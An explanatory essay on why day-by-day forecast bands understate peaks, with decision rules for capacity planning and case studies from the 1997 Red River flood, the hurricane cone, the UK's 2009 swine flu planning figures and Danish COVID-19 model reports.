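# Forecast summaries that understate extremes, and how they mislead planners

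## What a forecast band tells a planner

Forecasters of epidemics, floods and storms usually publish a chart with a central line showing a middling course of events and a shaded band showing the range they consider likely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams published forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths as central prediction intervals, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues describe in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2021). A central interval leaves out the same probability on each side, so a 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of an outcome above it and a 5% chance of one below. Hospitals, health departments and emergency services use these charts to decide how much to prepare. In several important cases, the peak they needed to prepare for was above the band.

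Suppose a hospital manager has a chart forecasting intensive-care demand for the coming winter. The central line rises to 60 occupied beds in January, and the top of the 90% band reaches 170. The manager must decide now how many beds to provide, because equipment and trained staff take weeks to arrange. Neither 60 nor 170 is the right number, because of how forecasters draw the chart.

### How forecasters make the band

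Forecasters start by running a model of the epidemic many times. Each run produces a trajectory, a simulated future with a value for every day of the winter, and the runs together form a simulation ensemble. The trajectories differ because nobody knows the model's inputs exactly (how fast the virus spreads, how many patients need intensive care) and because chance affects who infects whom. McCabe, Kont and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating uncertainty in epidemic models*, ran one model of daily deaths with varying inputs, then with random events, then with both. The trajectories spread much more widely with both than with either alone.

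Forecasters then usually summarise the simulation ensemble one day at a time. Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) describe the standard procedure in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*. Forecasters rank all the simulated values for a given day from smallest to largest and read off the quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of outcomes lies, so 90% of outcomes lie below the 90th percentile. For a 90% band, forecasters mark the 5th and 95th percentiles for each day and join the marks into a ribbon, called a pointwise band. The central line joins the daily medians and need not resemble any single trajectory. Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025) still use this method in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, a guide for American health departments, where they sample 10,000 combinations of inputs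 for the early phases of an outbreak and compute quantiles for each day.

The probability attached to a pointwise band applies to each day separately. If the model is right, demand on 20 January has a 95% chance of staying below the top of that day's band. But a planner wants to know how high demand will go on the worst day of the winter, whenever that falls. To estimate this, the planner can take the highest value from each simulated trajectory and look at the distribution of those values, called the peak distribution. When simulated epidemics peak in different weeks, as they often do, most are well below their own peaks on any given day, so a pointwise band can hide peaks that appear in nearly every trajectory.

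### The number of beds

Let *u* be the cost of each bed that is missing at the peak, *o* the cost of each bed that stands idle even then, and F(c) the probability that peak demand is no higher than c. Suppose the hospital has c beds and the manager is thinking about one more. With probability 1 − F(c) the peak exceeds c, and the extra bed saves *u*. With probability F(c) nobody needs the bed, and it wastes *o*. The bed is worth having as long as *u*(1 − F(c)) is larger than *o*F(c), so the manager should stop adding beds where the two are equal:

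F(c) = *u* / (*u* + *o*)

The best capacity is the *u*/(*u* + *o*) quantile of peak demand. This is the solution to what operations researchers call the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must order the day's papers before knowing how many people will buy one. Meteorologists have the same result in different notation. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) derives the 1 − C/L quantile as the best level of protection, where C is the cost of each unit of protection and L is the loss for each unit of damage without protection. An idle bed wastes C, so *o* = C. A missing bed costs L − C, because the hospital suffers the loss but saves the price of the bed, so *u* = L − C. With these values, *u*/(*u* + *o*) equals 1 − C/L.

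If a missing bed costs nine times as much as an idle one, the manager needs the 90th percentile of the peak distribution. High ratios are normal in this setting. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026), a study of intensive-care staffing, states that shortages typically cost far more than overstaffing. If the simulated peaks in the manager's forecast are spread evenly between 100 and 200 beds, the 90th percentile is 190. Taking the cost of one idle bed as the unit, the expected cost is 45 with 190 beds, 65 with 170 (the top of the band), 125 with 150 (the median peak), and 810 with the 60 beds of the central line.

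The number this rule requires differs from the top of a 90% band, though the two are easy to confuse. The top of the band is the 95th percentile of demand on a single day, and demand is at least as likely to pass a given level at some time in the winter as on a particular date. The top would be slightly too high if every trajectory peaked on the same day, but it can easily be too low when the simulated peaks fall on very different dates.

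The peak is the right target only because the manager sets capacity once. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* deals with a hospital that requests nurses some hours ahead for fixed-length shifts, and a quantile of demand for those hours is closer to what that hospital needs. The formula also gives a shortage the same weight however long it lasts, though duration can matter a good deal. McCabe and colleagues simulated intensive-care demand under two policies, one with restrictions on fixed dates and a reactive one with restrictions that began when enough patients were in intensive care. Demand passed a capacity of 1,500 beds in 50% of the simulations under fixed dates and in 70% under the reactive policy, but the reactive policy's shortages were shorter. The daily medians of the two policies looked very similar.

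A health authority that has to divide a fixed stock among several places must know how need in one place compares with need in another. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, show that the authority minimises expected unmet need by giving every place the same probability of having enough. They tested this on forecasts of American COVID-19 admissions for 3 January 2022, near the peak of the Omicron wave, with an imaginary stock of 15,000 units. One model, JHUAPL-Bucky, came second of ten on the weighted interval score, a standard measure that penalises wide intervals and outcomes outside them, but its forecasts led to the third-worst allocation. The best allocation came from CU-select, whose forecasts were too low in general but had the proportions between states roughly right. A good general score therefore does not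 guarantee that a forecast is good for a particular decision.

### Yes-or-no precautions

Many precautions are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a hospital postpones routine surgery. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L when the bad event happens, and the event has probability *p*, then not acting costs *p*L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when *p* is greater than C/L.

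The useful forecast here is an exceedance probability, the chance that demand passes a threshold such as the number of available beds. A precaution that costs 60% of the loss it prevents would be worth taking at the 70% probability in the simulations by McCabe and colleagues but not at the 50%, although the two median curves were nearly the same. In practice, the probability that justifies acting seems usually to be far lower. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects estimates of the ratio of cost to preventable loss (C/L) from weather-sensitive trades: 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, and 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft. An orchard owner with a ratio of 0.05 should protect the trees whenever the risk of frost exceeds 5%. Usually no frost will follow, but that doesn't mean the forecast or the decision was bad.

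The bed rule is the same rule applied to one bed at a time. With costs of 9 to 1, an extra bed costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10 if it is needed, so the manager keeps adding beds while the chance of needing the next one is above 10%.

Richardson points out that the model applies only when consequences can be expressed as numbers and the decision-maker cares only about average cost in the long run. A hospital that regards one catastrophic winter as worse than many wasteful ones should act at lower probabilities. L must also count only the loss that protection can prevent. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a training page from the American weather agency, assumes for simplicity that protection prevents all of the damage, but few hospital measures do that. The threshold is also correct only if the stated probabilities are. If events that forecasters put at 5% happen 20% of the time,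 a manager with a threshold of 10% will wrongly decide not to act.

### Forecasts, projections and planning scenarios

Charts that look identical can show a forecast, a projection or a planning scenario, which mean different things. In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) define a forecast as an unconditional prediction, in which forecasters try to include all the uncertainty, even about future policy and behaviour. In a projection, modellers state what would happen if given assumptions held, usually without saying how likely those assumptions are. A planning scenario may be a deliberately severe case that officials choose so that others will prepare for it, such as the British government's reasonable worst-case scenario.

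Brouwer and colleagues present a projection for Michigan from 5 April 2021. If transmission stayed the same, the median for four weeks later was 14,200 reported cases a day, with a 95% interval from 4,600 to 30,700. The median was 21,900 with transmission 25% higher and 7,400 with transmission 25% lower. The interval is wide, but it does not account for any change in transmission, and the authors warn that such projections are unlikely to come true as they stand.

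The bed rule and the cost-loss rule both need unconditional probabilities, so a manager who has only projections must also estimate how likely each scenario is, which is the hard part. Suppose that the hospital has a 5% chance of running out of beds if the present variant persists and a 60% chance if a new one arrives. If the manager puts the chance of a new variant at 20%, the overall risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60%, or 16%. A precaution with a threshold of 10% is then worthwhile, though it would not be at the 5% risk projected for the present variant. Runge and colleagues note that weighting a set of scenarios in this way can produce a proper forecast, if the scenarios together represent the full uncertainty.

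### Why an extreme falls outside the band

An actual peak can rise above the forecast band even when the epidemic model is quite good, because the day-by-day summary drops extremes that the simulations contain. A better model summarized the same way would leave the hospital manager with the same problem. Forecasters can fix it without running new simulations by publishing the distribution of simulated peaks, or the probability that demand will exceed the hospital's capacity.

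The model's uncertainty may instead be too narrow. Forecasters check for this by measuring coverage, the share of actual outcomes that fell inside the stated intervals. If forecasts are well calibrated, their stated probabilities match how often things happen, so 95% intervals have coverage near 95%. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) examined several teams' projections for the weeks in which the assumptions had stayed close to reality. For weekly cases, the 95% intervals of a typical single model contained about 40% of outcomes, while those of the multi-model ensemble, which combined the teams' results, contained 79%. Forecasters can reduce overconfidence by combining models that disagree or by widening the intervals in line with past errors. Reporting peaks does not correct it, because an overconfident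 model's peak distribution is also too narrow.

The assumptions behind a forecast band can also fail. In 7 of the 14 public rounds that Howerton and colleagues studied, a change in the dominant variant made events differ greatly from what the scenarios had assumed. Unanticipated variants emerged on average 22 weeks into the projection. Better calibration within a scenario does not solve this problem. Planners need scenarios that include the unwelcome possibility, some judgement of how likely it is, and a quick revision once the assumption has clearly failed.

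Analysts who have the trajectories can often tell afterwards which of these happened. If a reasonable share of the trajectories peaked as high as the real epidemic, the summary was at fault. If hardly any did, the analysts can rerun the model with the conditions that actually occurred. Brouwer and colleagues did a version of this for Michigan, where a 45% fall in transmission reproduced the later course of cases, admissions and deaths. If the corrected run still misses, the model is overconfident or wrong. Whether a miss counts as overconfidence or a failed assumption depends on the original claim. A new variant outside a projection's stated conditions doesn't count against its calibration, but a team that issued an unconditional forecast should have allowed for one.

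### How many misses are too many

A well-calibrated 90% band should miss 10% of outcomes, about half of them on the high side. Over 20 independent forecasts, such a band has an 88% chance of missing at least once, so a single miss is only weak evidence that the band is too narrow. Its chance of missing six or more times is only about 1%. However, weekly forecasts of one epidemic are far from independent. One unexpected surge can put a whole month outside the band, so 20 weeks of forecasts may amount to only two or three independent tests.

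Judging forecasts by the surges alone also favours forecasters who always predict high values. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a perfect forecaster, who made the best possible use of the available information, and an extremist, who added a large constant to each of the perfect forecaster's predictions. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist had the lower average error, at 1.16 compared with 1.35.

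Repeated misses during surges are a fault when there are more of them than the band allows. About five peaks in a hundred comparable seasons should land above the top of a 90% band, so five in ten seasons is too many. A fair test groups forecasts by something known when they were issued, such as whether admissions were already rising, and measures coverage within each group. Coverage over a whole season can hide poor coverage in the weeks that matter. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* reports 90% intervals that often had close to 90% coverage. For influenza, coverage was usually above 90%, but it dropped in mid-November, when admissions began to rise earlier than the forecasters had expected.

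## Flood, hurricane and influenza forecasts before 2020

In April 1997, American flood forecasters learned how harmful it can be to leave the range out of a forecast. The Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, on the Minnesota bank. Both cities had known since February that a record flood was likely, but they prepared for a river level of 52 feet, and the river rose to more than 54.

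### The 49-foot outlook at Grand Forks

The US National Weather Service published its first numerical outlook for the spring flood at the end of February. It gave two possible crests (the highest level the river would reach on the local gauge): 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet if a normal amount fell. The record was 48.8 feet, from 1979. *Forecasting Methodology*, a chapter of the agency's official assessment of the flood, explains that hydrologists ran their river model twice, with the same spring warm-up and the two amounts of precipitation. They didn't run it for a wetter spring than normal. Both figures were therefore projections, and neither came with a probability.

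The National Weather Service repeated the 49-foot figure twice in March. On 5 and 6 April, a blizzard brought the equivalent of one to three inches of rain. The service's timeline shows that forecasters kept citing 49 feet until 14 April, while they worked out how much water the blizzard had added. From 6 April they dropped the condition about normal precipitation, because more than the normal amount had already fallen. They raised the forecast to 50 feet on 14 April, to as much as 52 on the 17th, and to 53 and then 54 on the 18th. The levees were already failing that day, at river levels between 51.6 and 53 feet. The river crested at 54.35 feet.

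The National Research Council's workshop summary *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003) puts the damage in the two cities at $3.6 billion. Fewer than 20 of the 5,000 homes in one area escaped damage. The flood forced 50,000 people to leave, according to MPR News' *Flood forecasting improves after 1997 disaster* (2007), though nobody in the Grand Forks area died.

City officials had chosen 52 feet by adding a three-foot buffer to the 49-foot figure, but they had little information about how large the buffer should be. The service's past outlooks for East Grand Forks had typically been wrong by about 10%, or five feet at this height, and it had not reported that error with the forecast. The higher of the two outlook figures was also only a middle estimate, since the river had reached or passed it in six of 12 outlooks between 1980 and 1997.

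A rough calculation can treat the possible crests as a bell curve centred on 49 feet with a standard deviation of five feet, which is one way to read a typical error of 10%. The chance of a crest above 52 feet would then have been about 27%, and the chance of one as high as the actual crest about one in seven. A city willing to accept a 10% risk would have needed protection to about 55.4 feet. Twelve outlooks are little evidence for a bell curve, and the real uncertainty was probably larger, because nobody had measured how the river behaved above its 1979 level.

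### How officials read the number

Roger Pielke Jr., a policy researcher who studied the flood in *Who decides?* (1999), interviewed local decision-makers in May 1997. *Oceanography in the 21st Century*, an online textbook, quotes the results. Some had taken 47.5 and 49 feet as the ends of a range. Others had taken 49 feet as a maximum, as the local newspaper did on 8 April, or as the exact crest. Those who expected some error put it anywhere from one foot to six.

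The National Weather Service's own survey team heard much the same, and *Service Delivery*, another chapter of the agency's assessment, suggests why people trusted the number so much. Forecasters had repeated it for weeks, which made it seem more certain, although for much of that time they had no new information. It was also only 0.2 feet above the 1979 flood, which the city had survived. The agency intended the record-breaking figure as a warning, but many residents found it reassuring. The 1979 forecast had also been 49 feet, and it was right to within a few inches.

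The forecasts eventually rose, by half a foot or a foot at a time. Crews kept preparing to add one more foot to the levees until it was too late to move people and equipment to defend critical buildings or the higher neighbourhoods. Fargo, another city on the river, gave up certain streets to save the rest. If Grand Forks had known in March that the river had a one-in-ten chance of reaching 55 feet, it might have considered doing the same, though that would have been a hard choice while the streets were still dry.

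### Why the river rose higher

Most of the error came from converting predicted flow into river height. Flow is the volume of water passing each second, and forecasters convert it into height with a rating curve, which they draw from past measurements. For flows beyond the record, the service extended the curve mathematically. Analysts who later studied the river's hydraulics found a gap of about 3.8 feet between the height this curve gave for the service's simulated flow and the height the river reached. They attributed 2 feet to the very flat channel, where the same flow can produce different heights as a flood rises and falls; 0.8 feet to bridges; and 0.4 feet to a peak in the flow that the simulation had missed. They could not explain the remaining 0.6 feet.

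That leaves about a foot and a half of the error, roughly what forecasters added to their figure in the days after the blizzard. So the forecast was wrong both because it assumed normal precipitation and because its model was inaccurate at record flows. If the service had published outlooks for wetter and drier springs, most of the error would still have fallen outside their range. The US Army Corps of Engineers had a different rating curve, drawn up for a project it never built, which turned out to be more accurate.

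### Who was responsible

Ten years later, residents and forecasters still disagreed about who was to blame. In MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007), one resident recalled that the city had protected itself to 49 feet, then watched the forecast climb foot by foot until everyone had to leave. An accurate prediction, the resident said, "would have been very important". Mike Lukes, a hydrologist at the service's Grand Forks office, replied, "We gave it our best shot, but we didn't get it right."

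Pielke argued that forecasters should understand the uncertainty in their outlooks and find better ways to communicate it, but that local officials should decide how to fight a flood. The weather service should not decide how much risk a town runs. He also wanted towns to rely less on forecasts, since a misused prediction can do more harm than having none. The National Research Council's account describes how this division of duties had broken down in Grand Forks. Officials there wanted a single number, which the science could not justify, and by building to that number they in effect handed their decision to the weather service. The forecasters did not correct misreadings in the press.

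Morss and Wahl (2007), in *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction*, treated the case as a question of professional ethics, using a method from medical and business ethics. They identified, among other issues, the conflict between people's wish for certainty in a forecast and the risk of missing an event.

Pielke's division of duties seems right in principle, but it depends on forecasters supplying the odds. A city can't decide whether to accept a 10% or a 30% risk without knowing how often the forecasts are wrong and by how much. The service's general cautions to Grand Forks about uncertainty did not include those figures.

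### From one crest to a range of crests

Users disagreed when the survey team asked what they wanted instead. Some asked for a range and others for a single best estimate. Some wanted a range only if it was narrow, about two feet wide, and some said they would use only its highest value. Even so, the team recommended that the service extend a new system, already on trial in the Des Moines river basin, to the whole country.

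The new system runs the river model many times from current conditions, each time with the weather of a different past year. By 2009 the Red River forecasters were using 58 years, according to MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009). Each run gives one possible crest, and sorting the crests gives the chance that the river will pass any given level. A town deciding how high to build its levees needs this peak distribution. However, 58 years of weather provide very little information about a flood that happens once in 200 years, and if every run uses the same faulty rating curve, all the crests will be wrong in the same direction.

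The service did not change every forecast. Hoss (2013), in *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management*, found that its daily forecasts for the next four days still gave single water levels. These could be wrong by several feet and tended to be too low, by a larger margin for later days.

### The hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center's best-known map shows each storm's expected path inside a widening white area, often called the cone of uncertainty. The center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* describes the method it has used since 2007. Forecasters mark where they expect the centre of the storm to be at set times up to 120 hours ahead. For each of those times, they calculate the 67th percentile of the distances between forecast and actual positions over the previous five years. They draw a circle with that radius around the forecast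 position, then join the circles into a cone.

If two-thirds of past 48-hour forecasts were within 60 miles of the storm's actual position, for instance, the 48-hour circle would have a radius of 60 miles. The centre of a new storm should then be outside that circle about one time in three, which is often enough to mislead anyone who takes the edge of the cone as the limit of the danger. As with a pointwise band, the probability applies to each forecast time separately. A storm that moves more slowly than expected can be outside the circle for a given hour but still inside the cone.

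Because the circles are based on past errors, they are the same size whether a storm is easy or difficult to forecast. They also cover only the position of the storm's centre. Hurricane winds, rain and flooding from the sea can reach far beyond the centre, but forecasters would draw the same cone for a small storm and a very large one on the same track. A house outside a large storm's cone can therefore be in more danger than one inside a small storm's cone. The cone widens because forecasts are less accurate further ahead, but people can easily misread it as showing a growing storm, a mistake that researchers have studied in experiments.

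The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-27* (2026) announced that, after trials in 2024 and 2025, the standard cone map would show wind watches and warnings for inland areas as well as the coast from about 15 May 2026. Jacksonville Today's *See changes in store for 2026 hurricane forecasts* (2026) reported strong support for this in the trials. The cone still shows only the path of the storm's centre, but people inland can now see on the same map whether a wind warning covers them. The new map also shows all five days of the cone in solid white, instead of stippling days four and five.

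The National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-22* (2026) explains that the center issued an experimental cone alongside the standard map during the 2026 season and invited comments until 30 November. Forecasters build this cone from ellipses because errors in a storm's timing can differ in size from errors to the left or right of its track. They use the 90th percentile of past errors in each direction instead of the 67th, and the center expects each ellipse to contain the middle of the storm 90% of the time. However, if the two errors were independent and followed bell curves, an ellipse with its axes set at the two separate 90th percentiles would contain only about 74% of positions, so the center should check the 90% figure against actual storms.

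### The swine flu figures of 2009

British health officials had the opposite problem when a new influenza virus, H1N1 (swine flu), spread from Mexico in April 2009. They had spent years preparing for a pandemic that might kill 750,000 people in Britain. A planning document in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) derives such a figure by assuming that up to half the population falls ill and up to 2.5% of those people die. The document says this combination is relatively unlikely and could mislead, but still recommends the total as the reasonable worst case for national planning.

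British ministers published the first figures for the new influenza virus on 16 July 2009. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the independent review of the British response, records how the worst-case estimate fell as evidence came in.

| Published | Share of population ill, at most | Share of the ill who die, at most | Worst-case deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2009 | 30% | 0.35% | 65,000 |
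| 3 September 2009 | 30% | 0.1% | 19,000 |
| 22 October 2009 | 12% | | 1,000 more |

By 18 March 2010, 457 people in Britain were known to have died. The July figure was about 140 times as high.

The July figure may still have been reasonable. Planners choose a worst case because they hope to avoid it, and most pandemics should turn out milder. How deadly a virus is can also be hard to estimate early in an outbreak. Many people with H1N1 had mild symptoms or none, so doctors never counted them, which made the virus seem deadlier than it was. Hine, a former Chief Medical Officer for Wales, judged the overall response proportionate and effective, and defended ordering enough vaccine for everyone as insurance in case the virus became severe.

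The method of combining the inputs deserves more criticism. Several of Hine's interviewees objected that taking the most pessimistic value for every input produces an extremely unlikely result. Suppose the share of people who fall ill and the fatality rate each have a 5% chance of exceeding their worst-case values. If the two are independent and equally uncertain (and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale), the chance that deaths exceed the combined figure is only about 1%. With three such inputs, it falls to about 0.2%. A planner who believes the total is a one-in-20 case will therefore prepare for something much rarer.

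Hine also found that the figures had misled the public. The Chief Medical Officer for England had taken care to explain that 65,000 deaths was a figure to plan for, not a prediction, and many journalists understood this. But headlines were still alarming, and the impression spread that the government was predicting that many deaths. Meanwhile, people could see that most cases were mild, and Hine thought this mismatch could have damaged trust in the government. StrategicRISK reported in *An official inquiry finds that the UK was well prepared* that the government did face sharp criticism for overreacting.

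The British public had a worst case but no official forecast to compare it with, the reverse of the situation at Grand Forks, where people had a middle estimate but no extreme. After the first wave, government modellers produced forecasts of the second that Hine called very accurate, but officials never used them publicly because they were still concentrating on the planning figures.

Hine's review recommended that the government's scientific advisers release forecasts at regular intervals, so that any single figure would be less newsworthy and changes between forecasts would show how uncertain the science was. Hine wanted regular best estimates of spread and deaths to draw attention away from very unlikely events. The review also asked officials to reconsider how they calculated worst cases and whether to keep the phrase "reasonable worst case", which sounds fairly likely to many people.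 The British government was still using the phrase when COVID-19 arrived.

Hine left ministers to decide whether to pay for enough capacity to meet the 750,000 figure. The review also suggested that, early in a pandemic, ministers should choose openly between preparing for the worst case and preparing for the most likely outcome while watching for signs of something worse. Waiting is riskier when a country takes longer to add capacity. Vaccine orders and hospital beds take time, so a government that plans for the most likely outcome may find out too late that it needed more.

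### What forecasters believed by 2019

By 2019 a range or a set of probabilities had become the recommended way to present an uncertain forecast. Participants in the National Research Council's workshop had urged forecasters to give uncertainty in both words and numbers, explain where it came from, and report how accurate earlier forecasts had been. At a meteorological conference in January 2019, three forecasters from the weather service's Grand Forks office described the spring flood outlooks for the Red River, which were by then issued as probabilities, in *Communicating Probabilities for the Better Understanding of Flood Risk* (Knutsvig, Moore and Lee, 2019).

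Forecasters had also become wary of alarming figures. Participants at the workshop examined a March 2001 snowstorm for which television stations and private forecasters gave snowfall totals days in advance. One predicted 16 to 20 inches for Philadelphia. Heavy snow fell inland and in New England but mostly missed the big cities further south. The workshop's summary suggests that forecasters may have overreacted to a storm that had surprised them the year before. Participants warned that hype could make people less likely to believe the next forecast.

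A strong warning could also do good. In March 1997 the head of the weather service predicted on national television "more water than you've ever seen before", and sales of flood insurance rose sharply afterwards. The warning's vagueness may even have helped, since it gave people no specific water level to build defences to.

The two beliefs are compatible unless the top of the range is alarming. Forecasters must then decide how much of the extreme to show. The advice from these years offered little help with that decision and didn't specify what a range should cover. The Red River outlooks gave the chance of each possible crest, whenever it came, while the hurricane cone gave likely positions hour by hour. When COVID-19 arrived, epidemic forecasters mostly drew their bands as the cone did, one day or week at a time.

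## The 2020 finding that day-by-day bands hide epidemic peaks

In July 2020, Jonas Juul, Kaare Græsbøll, Lasse Engbo Christiansen and Sune Lehmann of the Technical University of Denmark posted a paper on a fault in the usual forecast band, which can leave out an epidemic's peak even when every simulation behind it has a peak. All four were advising the Danish health authorities at the time, and according to the university's press release, *New approach can improve COVID-19 predictions worldwide* (2020), they noticed the fault partly through that work. The paper was published in *Nature Physics* that December.

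Juul and colleagues illustrate the fault with an imaginary island, Transmithaca, whose officials must prepare for an epidemic. Modellers simulate the epidemic many times and summarise the results one day at a time as a band. The officials expect a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 based on the band, but every simulated epidemic goes above 4,000.

The band hides these peaks because they fall on different days. Officials who prepared for 3,000 would run short in every simulated future. More simulations would smooth the band without changing its height.

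### Why the band is never higher than the peaks

Let x(t) be a trajectory's value on day t, and let m be its peak, meaning its highest value on any day. Then m ≥ x(t) for every t.

Now take any day and any level c. A trajectory whose peak is no higher than c cannot be above c on that day. If P stands for the share of trajectories, then

P(m ≤ c) ≤ P(x(t) ≤ c)

Suppose c is the 90th percentile of the peaks. At least 90% of the trajectories then have peaks no higher than c, so at least 90% of them are no higher than c on day t, and that day's 90th percentile must be c or lower. The argument works for every day and every percentile. If Q is some percentile of the peaks and q(t) is the same percentile of the values on day t, then

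Q ≥ the highest value of q(t) on any day

The highest point of a pointwise percentile line can therefore never be higher than the same percentile of the peaks. This applies to both edges of a band, so the band can also make the mildest epidemics look milder than they are.

The two sides are equal if the trajectories keep the same order throughout, so that the tenth-highest on the first day is the tenth-highest every day. Each percentile line then follows a single trajectory, and the line's highest point is that trajectory's peak. The two sides differ when trajectories cross, as they do when one epidemic is falling while another is still rising.

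A small example shows how far weekly percentiles can fall below the peaks. Ten simulated epidemics peak in ten successive weeks, one in each week. Each has 100 patients in its peak week, 50 in the weeks immediately before and after, and none at any other time. In the fifth week, one epidemic has 100 patients, two have 50 and seven have none. By the nearest-rank method, the 90th percentile is the ninth of these ten values sorted from the smallest, which is 50. It is also 50 in each of the other nine weeks, and the median is 0 in all ten. But every epidemic peaks at 100, so the median and every other percentile of the peaks are 100.

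In this example, the top of a 90% band would be at 100, because with only ten epidemics the 95th percentile is the highest value. If thirty epidemics peaked in thirty successive weeks, the top of the band would also be at 50.

The band in this example also makes the epidemic look longer than it is. Each simulated epidemic is severe and over in three weeks, but the 90th percentile stays at 50 for ten weeks, which looks like a long, moderate epidemic. A hospital that read the chart this way might hire staff for a whole season and still have too few in the worst week.

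A planner who has only the daily or weekly percentiles can put limits on the chance that demand passes a given level at some time, though the limits may be too wide to help. That chance is at least the chance for the worst single week, and at most the sum of the chances for all the weeks. If demand has a 2% chance of passing the number of beds in each of 20 weeks, the chance that it does so at least once ranges from 2%, if the same trajectories are above that number every week, to 40%, if different ones are above it each week. The planner would need the trajectories to tell which figure is closer.

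### The Danish reports of spring 2020

Statens Serum Institut, Denmark's infectious disease agency, set up an expert group on 19 March 2020 to model the epidemic. In their overview of the Danish models, *Overblik over udviklingen af modeller til vurdering af ændringer i restriktioner*, Græsbøll and Christiansen (2021) recall that the group had two weeks to produce its first report. The government wanted to know how lifting various restrictions would affect hospitals.

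The group's main model, described in Statens Serum Institut's *Teknisk gennemgang af modellerne* (2020), divided the population into people over and under 60 and moved them between stages such as susceptible, infectious, in hospital and in intensive care. For the first report, Statens Serum Institut's *Ekspertrapport* (2020), the modellers ran 1,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible range. They discarded runs that looked very different from the Danish epidemic up to then, weighted the rest by how well they fitted it, and drew their charts from the weighted percentiles.

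That first report did give figures for peak intensive-care demand, which were 277 patients (95% interval 104 to 653) under the most cautious reopening plan and 434 (87 to 1,199) under the boldest. These were the figures hospitals needed if the modellers had taken each simulation's own peak. The modellers did not explain whether they had done this or had used the highest points of the daily percentiles, which could have been much lower.

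The later reports that spring relied more on daily percentiles. In Statens Serum Institut's *Ekspertrapport af den 6. maj 2020* (2020), the group described the band that held the middle half of the simulations as the "most likely course" of the epidemic. As the example of the ten epidemics shows, such a band may not look like the course of any epidemic. The group also told readers to take the risk of more extreme courses seriously.

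The charts of 6 May also ended too soon to show many of the peaks. Under the plans for wider reopening, the number of intensive-care patients stayed below 100 until the end of the simulated period, but in some simulations it was still rising then. The group noted that many of these simulations peaked in the following month, and left the peaks out because their height was too uncertain.

A week later the group summarised its results for a single date, 1 July, in Statens Serum Institut's *Tillægsrapport af den 13. maj 2020* (2020). If adults went back to behaving as they had before the epidemic, 75% of simulations had fewer than about 300 patients in hospital across the country on that date. On 20 May the group extended its simulations to 1 October for the two regions with the most infection. In the capital region alone, with the same reopening and behaviour, the 75th percentile was 297 patients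 on 1 July and 1,396 on 1 August. The figure for 1 July may have been a fair reading of the model, but hospitals could learn almost nothing from it about the month after.

The tables in Statens Serum Institut's *Tillægsrapport af den 20. maj 2020* (2020) also contain signs that the trajectories were crossing. These are the figures for patients in hospital in the capital region if the government reopened everything under discussion and nobody kept their distance:

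| | 1 July | 1 August | 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 68 | 160 | 329 |
| 75th percentile | 530 | 2,487 | 1,590 |
| 95th percentile | 1,502 | 4,245 | 2,498 |

During August the two upper percentiles fell by more than a third, while the lowest doubled. Some simulated epidemics must therefore have been declining while others were still growing. Anyone relying on these daily figures would underestimate the peak distribution, but the tables don't contain enough information to calculate by how much.

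The group based its main conclusion on the 75th percentile. At that percentile, if all adults kept their distance and followed the hygiene advice, hospitals in the two regions would have no more patients than they had already coped with, even after most of the proposed reopening. Only the last phase, which included universities and gyms, brought a risk of more patients.

This means that at least 75% of the simulations were below the hospitals' earlier load on each separate day. A reader could easily take it to mean a 75% chance that the hospitals would never exceed that load. The share of simulations that stayed below it all summer could be no higher than the share on the worst day, and may have been much lower. The tables give some reason for concern. In the capital region, with everything but the last phase reopened and full distancing, the 75th percentile fell from 119 patients on 1 July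 to 85 on 1 September, but the 95th percentile rose from 274 to 426.

The 75th percentile would be a low standard even if the group had applied it to the peaks. By the bed rule, it suits a hospital where a missing bed is three times as bad as an idle one, and the ratio in an epidemic is probably higher. The Danish summary therefore understated the need for beds both by using a low percentile and by calculating it separately for each day.

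### What the modellers told readers

The expert group knew about the difficulty at least seven weeks before the preprint appeared. In the report of 20 May, it warned that over the longer period individual simulations would peak at very different heights and on very different dates. To illustrate this, it drew six of the 500 simulations over the band in one chart. It explained that on any given day 75% of simulations had fewer patients than the top of the darker band, and that some trajectories near that line could be rising while others were falling.

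The group said the dates varied because the peak depended heavily on the share of infected people who needed hospital treatment, which nobody knew well. The modellers had fitted every simulation to the same hospital admissions, so a low share meant many more people had already caught the virus. Immunity would then build up faster and the epidemic would probably peak sooner.

An earlier covering note, Statens Serum Institut's *Ledsagende notat til ekspertrapport*, had told officials to look at the variation between simulations as well as the averages. This was good advice, but an official who considered the whole width of a pointwise band would still have misjudged the peak.

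### How many peaks the band left out

Juul and colleagues measured the problem in an ensemble of 500 Danish trajectories. They checked whether each trajectory's peak was above the 75th percentile for the day it occurred. This was true of 67% of the peaks with the worst assumption about distancing, 54% with the moderate assumption and 38% with the best.

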